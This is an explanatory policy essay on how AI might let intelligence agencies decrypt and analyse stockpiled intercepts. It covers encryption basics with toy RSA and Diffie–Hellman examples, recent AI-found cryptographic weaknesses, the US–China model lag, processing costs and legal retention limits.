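Software can transcribe, search and link only the material it can read. Encryption now protects most web traffic, as well as calls and messages on apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, so an agency that taps a cable records a great deal it cannot read. A better language model doesn't directly help, because models rely on patterns, and good encryption leaves none in the content that anyone knows how to use without the key.

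AI could still help an agency decrypt such material by discovering new mathematics, finding mistakes in how people used encryption, or helping hackers steal keys. In late 2026, two American companies announced that their models had made mathematical discoveries of this kind.

### What encryption leaves visible

An eavesdropper can still see which internet addresses exchange data, when, and how much. Suppose an official's phone and a journalist's phone both exchange steady traffic with a messaging company's servers during the same 40 minutes one Thursday evening. A single overlap is weak evidence of contact, because millions of people use the service, but if it happens on ten Thursdays, the two are probably talking to each other.

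An agency can find such coincidences in records that are years old, but the coincidences won't show whether the official was leaking documents or having an affair. People can also hide some of this information by sending their traffic through a relay that serves many users.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Agencies can store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it when better methods exist, a practice known as harvest now, decrypt later. In December 2026, the NSA (2026) stated as fact that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. It gave no examples and did not mention its own collection. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials worry because some of the data could still do damage if decrypted ten years later.

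American rules let agencies keep encrypted communications longer than most other communications. The NSA's minimization procedures for Section 702, which restrict what it does with Americans' communications that it picks up while targeting foreigners, let it keep encrypted communications for as long as its codebreakers are working on them or could use them in their work. The 2009 version, which Snowden leaked, already contained this provision.

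Congress made a similar exception in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015. Section 309 sets a general five-year limit on keeping certain communications that agencies collect without a court order. The limit does not apply to communications that are "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". The second half of that phrase could cover an unencrypted call in which "wedding" seems to mean a delivery of weapons.

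Encryption was much less common when Congress wrote this exception. Today even an ordinary visit to a shopping website is encrypted, so the exception could cover most of the traffic crossing a cable. The law permits agencies to keep such traffic but doesn't require them to, and storage costs money. The NSA has not published how much it keeps.

### Two recorded sessions

How much an agency gains from breaking one key depends on how the two computers agreed on that key. For example, a foreign agency might record the link over which a trade ministry's officials read their email.

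In 2012 the ministry's mail server uses RSA, a system in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. When an official logs in, the laptop picks a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. Both computers then use that secret to encrypt the session. The agency records the whole exchange, including the encrypted secret.

The public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on AI and cryptography, gives the steps by which an attacker who finds those primes can calculate the private key. They are easy to follow with tiny numbers:

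1. The primes are 5 and 11, so *N* is 55. The public key also includes an exponent, here 3.
2. To send the secret 7, the laptop calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13.
3. An eavesdropper who factors 55 calculates (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40, then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. That number is 27, since 3 × 27 = 81.
4. The eavesdropper raises 13 to the 27th power and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, the secret.

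55 is easy to factor, but the numbers in real keys have hundreds of digits. The ministry uses the same key for two years. If the agency obtains the private key in 2026, whether by factoring *N*, bribing an administrator or finding an old backup, it can decrypt every session it recorded in those two years.

By 2022 the ministry has switched to a method called Diffie–Hellman, which provides forward secrecy if the computers use new random numbers for each session. In another small example, both computers work with the number 5 and the prime 23. The laptop picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23, and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23, and sends the remainder, 19. The laptop then raises 19 to the 6th power, and the server raises 8 to the 15th. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. They then delete the 6 and the 15.

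The eavesdropper has only 8 and 19 and must work out one of the deleted numbers, which is impractical with numbers as large as those used in practice. The server still has a long-term key but uses it only to prove its identity, so an agency that steals the key in 2026 cannot use it to read emails from 2022. If the agency recorded 10,000 sessions in each period, it could open all the 2012 sessions with one break but would need 10,000 breaks to open all the 2022 sessions.

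Forward secrecy has limits. In older systems, many servers used the same large prime, so an attacker could do most of the work once and reuse it on every session. Forward secrecy also doesn't protect against a discovery that makes each session cheap to break. If the cost per session fell from $1 million to $1, the cost of opening 10,000 sessions would fall from $10 billion to $10,000.

Websites adopted forward secrecy gradually. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects web connections, dropped the RSA method of sending secrets. Older traffic in a stockpile is therefore easier to decrypt in this respect, and much of the web traffic from before 2013 was not encrypted.

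Careless key generation can make old traffic even more vulnerable. Devices with poor random number generators have sometimes produced keys that share a prime factor. If one key were 55 and another 65, anyone who had both could quickly find the common factor, 5, without factoring either number from scratch. As with the duplicated Soviet pads behind Venona, collecting more material to compare improves the chance of finding a match.

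### Why AES is a separate obstacle

Computers use RSA or Diffie–Hellman only to agree on a key. They encrypt the messages themselves with a symmetric cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how a sender commonly encrypts a file with an AES key, encrypts that key with RSA, and sends both.

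Trying every AES key would take far too long. The version with the shortest keys has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An agency that breaks the RSA step gets the AES key without this search.

That shortcut isn't always available. A military unit may receive its AES keys by courier, leaving no RSA step to break. The agency may also have started recording after the two computers agreed on a key, and so lack the part of the exchange it would need to attack.

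AI has made some progress against weakened forms of AES. The cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a new attack on one such version in July. The model also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither result affected any system in use.

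The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. An attack on AES that is faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run is harder to check.

### Google DeepMind's two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

On November 6, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, notes that modern systems almost always use keys of at least 2048 bits, which DeepMind said remain safe.

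One weakness concerns digital signatures, which prove that a document or software update came from its stated sender. Before signing, many systems add fixed data called padding to make forgery harder. The agents found that padding stops helping once an attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that they forged a signature in a simulation using the equivalent of 391 years of work by one processor core, compared with 1,380 years for an earlier attack on the same test key.

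This attack would not decrypt stored emails. The attacker must first get the signing device to answer about 4 billion requests, which is impossible with only a recording from 2012. Even with those answers, the attacker would not learn the private key, though a forged signature could help a hacker get into a system that still accepts such keys.

The other weakness matters more for a stockpile because the agents devised a way to do one large calculation in advance and reuse it to factor many 1024-bit keys. Each additional key would take about 30 times less computation. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet built the software.

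### The announcements of December 2 and 5

On December 2 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies judged in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries.

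The same day, the NSA advised operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break some current encryption if anyone built a powerful enough one (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the American effort. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

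The NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that none of these methods were approved for national security systems and that the NSA did not describe any of them as broken or weakened. The list is therefore poor evidence of what the discoveries were.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that, according to experts, there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so they are not programming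 errors that a software update could correct.

The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

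The joint statement of December 5 described the newly disclosed weaknesses as unrelated to four papers that Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. One paper describes new ways a quantum computer could attack the standards, though these attacks would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic nevertheless said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

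Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether anyone could use the weaknesses to read recorded traffic. Internet cryptography includes signatures as well as encryption, and a weakness in signatures would not reveal old messages. "No immediate threat to the public" could also describe an attack that costs a government millions of dollars per key. Such an attack would hardly matter to most people but could matter a great deal to a foreign ministry.

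The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks foreign codes. If the weaknesses make it possible to decrypt old traffic, the agency may have had a head start on reading its own stockpile. Nobody has confirmed this, and the NSA has publicly discussed only defense.

### What it would cost to open old traffic

The best public evidence of how much computing it takes to break RSA encryption comes from factoring records. Two teams set records in September 2026 with help from AI. A team at the coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit test number. Stephen Weis, working with Anthropic's Claude, factored the slightly larger RSA-896 in ten days, using the equivalent of about 30 years of work by one graphics processor.

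*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that the Cognition run cost about $400,000. It finds that AI made both projects perhaps four to eight times faster by doing the engineering, while the mathematical method stayed the same. It also estimates that a 1024-bit key would cost about $30 million to factor today, and that a 2048-bit key is still about 100 billion times too hard for ordinary computers. The difficulty of factoring a key rises much faster than its length.

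Working on many keys together lowers the price of each. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, showed this in theory. They measured cost using a quantity *L* that grows with the number *N* to be factored:

*L* = exp((ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

The lowest known computing effort for factoring one key was roughly *L*^1.976. In a batch of about *L*^0.5 keys, it fell to roughly *L*^1.704 per key. For 1024-bit keys, *L*^0.5 is about six million, and few organizations besides a large intelligence agency would have recorded traffic protected by that many keys. These formulas leave out terms that can be large at real key sizes, so they cannot give a price in dollars.

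DeepMind's method allows a rough calculation. Antipov reported that the preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key. Assume that this is $30 million and that each key then costs a thirtieth as much, or $1 million:

| Number of 1024-bit keys | Cost of factoring each separately | Cost with shared preparation | Average per key with shared preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $31 million | $31 million |
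| 10 | $300 million | $40 million | $4 million |
| 100 | $3 billion | $130 million | $1.3 million |
| 1,000 | $30 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.03 million |

The true saving might be larger. WATTBA reported the thirtyfold reduction relative to earlier methods of attacking many keys together, so each key would take fewer resources to break than assumed in the table.

A state with a large stockpile gains from this in two ways. It can spread the cost of preparation over more keys worth attacking, and each key it breaks opens more messages. If one agency recorded 2 million of the ministry's emails from 2012, a $30 million break costs it $15 an email. A rival that recorded 20,000 of them pays $1,500 an email for the same key. A state that recorded none gains nothing, however good its AI, because the ministry moved to better encryption in 2022 and it is too late to collect emails sent under the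 old key.

Decrypted emails also need no transcription, unlike stored calls. But the traffic that is cheapest to decrypt is at least 12 years old, because most websites replaced their 1024-bit keys by about 2014, and it is probably useful mainly for identities and contacts. An agency also has to choose which key to break before it can read anything, so it must judge from metadata alone whether a server's traffic is worth $30 million. And it may have stolen the keys or hacked the mailboxes of the most obvious targets, such as a foreign ministry, years ago for much less.

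Newer traffic is more likely to contain something useful, but most of it combines longer keys with forward secrecy. To decrypt much of it, an agency would need an attack on each session's key exchange that takes little computation, and no one has publicly demonstrated one for the methods that modern browsers use.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", in June 2026. Matishak and Martin reported that the order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must use it for key agreement by 2030 and for signatures by 2031.

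The earlier deadline for keys makes sense if the main worry is harvesting. An eavesdropper can record a message in 2029 and decrypt it in 2040, whereas a forged signature works only on a system that still accepts it. But some signatures are built into hardware, and the NSA warned that some equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so buyers have to think ahead to 2040 when they order it.

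The military and intelligence networks that the NSA oversees follow a separate schedule called CNSA 2.0. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the schedule's next deadline is January 1, 2027, after which new purchases for these networks generally have to meet the standard. The NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. It also wants equipment that can switch algorithms easily, because today's replacements may not last.

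Quantum computers were the original reason for the move, and the estimated size of the machine needed to break 2048-bit RSA has fallen quickly. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* traces the estimate from a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Google then cut it to about one million, which is still far more than any existing machine has.

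None of these deadlines protects a message that someone has already recorded. If a diplomat uses an old system in 2029 to send a cable that must stay secret for 25 years, the old encryption has to hold until 2054, even if the embassy installs new equipment the following week.

Agencies can also record traffic protected by post-quantum encryption, in case someone eventually breaks the new algorithms. Many browsers and websites guard against this by combining an older key exchange with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper would have to break both to read the recorded traffic.

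## How quickly rivals could do the same

To match the leader, a rival needs a capable model, enough computing power to run it, a stockpile worth reading, and an agency able to use the findings. A good enough model is the easiest of the four to get, since Chinese companies give theirs away. Public debate still concentrates on the model, because researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

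### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express a country's lag as the time since the leader had a model of equal ability. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, maintains an index that combines many tests, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

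The index is not precise enough to measure a rival's lag to within a month or two. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from the same month as Kimi.

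The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI added private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained their models on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models were 8 to 10 months behind, than on public ones, where they were 4 to 6 months behind. The private tests are probably the better guide here, because nobody has trained a commercial model on an agency's secret intercepts either.

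CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implied a lag of about six months, because the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

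A harder test a week later showed a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. A model can match its rivals at building an attractive website and still be much worse at a long task in which each step depends on the last.

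The lag may now be changing, but people disagree about the direction. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on China, wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example still implied a lag, because an American developer judged a Chinese model comparable, at building cyberattacks, to an American one from five months earlier. The same month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American restrictions could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

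### Which tasks need the best model

A lag in months does not show how much worse the older model is at a particular job. CAISI's method helps here. It treats models like students taking an exam, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high:

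| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 50 percent | 93 percent |
| Hard | 1 percent | 12 percent |

An agency would barely notice the difference on easy tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but only 46 percent against 79 percent on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI tested mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning. None of these closely resembles listening to two relatives talk indirectly about a subject, so nobody outside the agencies knows how large the lag is for intercepts.

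The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that people should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than only by how far behind they are. That advice suits stockpiled intercepts because most of the work is telling a call about valves from a call about dinner, and open-weight models already do that kind of sorting competently. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. The investor was guessing about business use, but a store of phone calls probably has an even larger share of routine material.

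The best models matter more when the evidence is scattered. In the search tests described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did far better on the hardest questions than two much smaller open-weight models. The best models may also matter more for interpreting pictures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the best score on a test of furniture assembly from photographs rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. An agency trying to tell from an old photograph what workers were building might therefore gain a lot by waiting a short time.

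Once a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can follow a particular kind of conversation, every state with a stockpile of intercepts and enough chips can use it. Russia has no company near the frontier, but its agencies can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 as easily as anyone else.

### What it would cost to read 200 million hours

One example of a large store is the data Microsoft held in the Netherlands for the Israeli military, which was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If it were all speech, 100,000 people would need a year to listen to it. At 150 words a minute, it would contain about 1.8 trillion words, or roughly 2.7 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read everything once for $2.7 million and a hundred times for $270 million.

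Real prices are close to that. CAISI listed input prices of $1.74 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.75 for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, so reading the transcripts once would cost $4.7 million or $2 million, respectively. Paying for output would add about $500,000 if DeepSeek's model wrote notes a twentieth as long as the transcripts, or $9.4 million if it reasoned at length and wrote as much as it read.

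Asking many questions at once is much cheaper than asking them one at a time over several years. DeepSeek charges 1.45 cents per million tokens for text its system has just processed and still holds in memory. An agency with 100 questions ready could ask all of them about one transcript before moving to the next, and the reading would cost about $8.6 million instead of $470 million, excluding the cost of the answers. If the agency thought of a new question the next year, it would have to pay for a full reading again.

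Software also has to transcribe the calls. Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour and transcribes 100 times faster than people speak. Each hour of audio then costs two cents, and the whole store costs $4 million. People still have to check the results. Assume that calls last three minutes, so that the store contains 4 billion of them, and that the software flags one in a thousand:

| Step | Assumption | Cost |
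|---|---|---|
| Transcribe everything | 2 cents per hour of audio | $4 million |
| Read everything once and write short notes | DeepSeek V4 Pro's listed prices | $5.2 million |
| Reread the most promising 1 percent with a better model | $50 per million tokens | $1.4 million |
| Have linguists check 4 million flagged calls | Five minutes each at $50 an hour | $16.7 million |

The total is about $27 million, and people account for more than half of it. The checking would occupy 167 linguists for a year. Any large state could afford this, but it might struggle, as the FBI did, to find enough trustworthy people who understand the right dialect.

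These figures assume that all the stored data was calls, but outsiders do not know how much of it was. If only a tenth was, every cost in the table falls by nine-tenths. The figures could also be too low, because reporters converted terabytes to hours using fairly high-quality audio. At ordinary telephone quality, the same space would hold about twice as many hours.

Storing the recordings may well cost more than reading them. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft estimated in 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, though this was for more than storage. The unit's leaders also hoped to multiply the stored data tenfold. Reading all of it would still cost only about $50 million at these prices.

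### Whether chip controls would stop a rival

Computing power limits Chinese companies mainly when they train models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Reading takes far less computing than training. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token performs about 100 billion operations per token, so reading a store of 2.7 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²³ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used about 16 times as many to train V3.2. If an advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips could read the store in about eight days.

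The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers abroad. In November 2026, the US government introduced a rule on such remote access.

The rule would do little to stop a Chinese intelligence agency from reading what it already has. An agency is unlikely to send secret intercepts to a commercial data center in another country, where the owner or a foreign government might look at them or cut off the service, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200. A Chinese agency would use chips inside China, and it needs only thousands of them for a few weeks. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes how China obtains what it needs legally and illegally.

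The rule might delay the next Chinese model and so lengthen the lag on the hardest calls. American officials are also trying to stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If Chinese progress depends heavily on this, a crackdown could slow it a lot. But analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think copying is not the only explanation for that progress, because Chinese companies have also become more efficient. Neither measure affects the models that agencies around the world have already downloaded.

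### What rivals have stored

A rival can download a model in an afternoon, but it cannot go back and record a call from 2012. Governments also hide their holdings better than companies hide their models, so a comparison has to rest on the few collections that have become public:

| State | Best-documented holdings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Communications of foreign targets, nearly 350,000 of them in 2025, and bulk collection abroad | Official figures and Snowden's documents |
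| China | American personnel files, phone companies' call records, and some private communications | Official American statements |
| Russia | Calls and messages that phone companies inside Russia must store | Russian law |

The Chinese call records come from a hacking group that Microsoft named Salt Typhoon. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

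Much of the data the statement describes is metadata, so language models would add less to it than to recorded conversations. They could still help combine it with the personnel files China had stolen earlier. If call records show that someone regularly phoned a government laboratory from an unknown number, the files might suggest that the phone belonged to a particular employee's brother.

If the information about court orders shows whose phones the FBI was tapping, China could also use it to work out which of its agents were under suspicion and warn them. A careful reader could do this from a short list without a frontier model, and the list would be most useful in the first few weeks.

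Russia's best-documented store of communications is domestic. A 2016 law, usually called the Yarovaya law, requires phone companies to keep the content of calls and messages for up to six months and the metadata for three years. Russian security services can demand this material. It would help them against dissidents and against foreign diplomats who use Russian networks, but it would reveal little about conversations in Washington or Berlin. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much its agencies copy and keep for longer, or how much they have intercepted abroad.

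A rival's stockpile could be useful even if it looked nothing like the American one. China mostly wants to know about Americans, Taiwanese and its own citizens abroad, and a modest store of their conversations might be more useful to it than everything the NSA has recorded in the Middle East. The main American advantage is probably that much of the world's traffic crossed American cables unencrypted for years. A rival that didn't record that traffic at the time can now get it only by stealing the recordings from someone who kept them.

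AI may make such theft easier. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. An intelligence agency's archive would be much better protected, but a small phone company's years of call records might not be.

### What American agencies are doing with AI

In an April 2026 speech, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis gave the fullest public account of the agency's use of AI. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, saying that nobody had been involved in writing it. Neither article gives the report's subject or explains who checked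 it, so the milestone is hard to judge. Summarizing foreign news would be much easier than assessing a foreign leader's intentions.

Under Ellis's plans, AI "coworkers" would help draft judgments, check them against the agency's standards and flag trends, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Semafor reported that the CIA expects to have them in all its analytic software within two years. Ellis thought that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Rivals may be only months behind in models, so the agency could lose its lead before the two-year rollout is complete.

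The NSA holds far more intercepts than the CIA, and its officials have also mostly described AI as something they are still working out how to use. In September 2026, David Imbordino said analysts would probably soon use AI to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than they can now, when it can take days or weeks. Imbordino heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, so he may not have been describing the offices that handle foreign phone calls. He also would not have revealed a secret success at a public conference.

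GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* quoted Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, as saying "we want access to all models". He also said that people give the final approval that an AI system complies with the law. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program. According to Defense One, the program lets developers give the government certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The purpose is to test the models' hacking abilities. If the NSA could also use them on intercepts, it would gain up to another month on its rivals, but no official has said that it can.

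American agencies may also be unable to use some of the best American models. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Ellis did not name the company, but he said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its work and was looking for several suppliers. A Chinese agency that downloads a Chinese open-weight model does not face this risk, because the developer cannot see how the agency uses the model or take it back.

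### What is known about Chinese military intelligence

The best public evidence on China is *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future. The study drew on military newspapers, research papers, patent applications and purchasing records from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and China's defense industry. It concluded that the PLA had designed intelligence tools based on generative AI and had probably bought some.

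One patent application comes close to the subject of stockpiles. In December 2024 a state-owned defense research institute proposed training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The institute said the model could support every stage of intelligence work, but it may never have built the model or had permission to use real intercepts. The purchases Haver found were for work on public sources and on foreign science and technology.

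Haver judged that the PLA had very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rapidly in early 2025 and was probably using them for intelligence. The judgment about intelligence use rests on a defense contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based tool, and Haver warned that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate. Even before DeepSeek's models were available, researchers from a PLA academy and civilian universities had used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build a model for public-source intelligence.

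Chinese researchers worry about many of the same things as American ones. Those who adapted Llama wrote that current models made things up too often for direct use on public sources. Others complained that they lacked suitable training material, partly because it was difficult to train a model on state secrets. Haver added that a model trained to conform to Communist Party ideology, or on analysts' ideologically biased reports, may give commanders the answers that the Party prefers. American agencies have this problem to a lesser degree.

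Broader studies suggest that these experiments were part of a wider effort. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's summary of the study, the PLA was pursuing AI in all domains of warfare. The Pentagon's annual report on China, as described by DefenseScoop (2025), said that Beijing had continued to invest in AI for collecting and analyzing intelligence. But the requests show only what the PLA wanted to acquire, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues) found that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to see how hard it would be to integrate AI.

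All of this evidence concerns the military. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, does not publish such purchasing requests, though it would have at least as much use as the military for old recordings of foreign officials. Most of the evidence also dates from 2025 or earlier, before the release of the models that American testers placed only months behind the frontier. It does not show that either country's agencies are clearly ahead in using AI.

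### How the delays add up

The leader's real head start depends on how fast both agencies work as well as on the models. Call an agency's delay the time between the release of a suitable model in its country and the day the agency has read its stockpile with it. The head start is then the lag between the models, plus the rival's delay, minus the leader's:

| Model lag | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Leader's head start |
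|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 3 months | None; the rival finishes 4 months earlier |

The last row is plausible, since American agencies were still waiting to use GPT-4 for top-secret work 14 months after its release. A similar delay could use up the whole lead before an agency had analyzed any calls.

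With the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 processors could transcribe and read 200 million hours of audio in about three months, and 10,000 could do it in nine days. Checking the flagged calls is slower. An agency would need 167 linguists to review all 4 million in a year, or about 290 to finish within a seven-month head start. It could also check the most promising tenth first, which 29 linguists could finish in the same seven months.

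A head start of four to nine months is probably long enough for a well-prepared agency to find and check the most promising leads in old material. But the head start applies only to calls that the newest models can follow and older ones can't. For most of the stockpile there may be no head start, because models that anyone can download are already good enough to read it. A rival that starts reading those calls today with an open-weight model will finish before an American agency that waits a year for permission to use a better one.

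Those few calls might still matter a great deal. If only the newest model could identify one of the leader's agents from the rival's recordings, a seven-month head start might give the leader enough time to bring the agent home. If the leader took eight months to act, the rival might identify the agent first.

A rival that stays seven months behind reads new traffic with a model like the one the leader had seven months ago. Suppose 1,000 important calls arrive each month, and the leader's model finds 850 of them while the rival's finds 800. The leader finds 50 more than the rival each month for as long as that gap lasts, or 350 more over seven months. If both models improve until they find 960 and 950, the leader finds only ten more a month, even though the rival is still seven months behind.

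The rival can keep the recordings it did not understand and process them again when its models improve. It would then recover the names and relationships in the 350 calls, and that information stays useful for years. But if one of the calls gave the date of an attack, the rival would learn it up to seven months late.

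## Legal limits on keeping and searching stored communications

A head start in AI would help American agencies only with recordings they have kept and are allowed to search. Two sets of rules mostly determine what they can keep and search. Section 702 covers communications that American phone and internet companies must hand over, and Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers most collection abroad. Both mainly protect "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and most American organizations), so they restrict what an agency can do with an American's call much more than with a Chinese official's.

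### What may still be in the American stockpile

The usual retention limit is five years. Just Security explains that, under both authorities, agencies must delete most information about Americans that nobody has reviewed by then, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorized foreign intelligence requirement.

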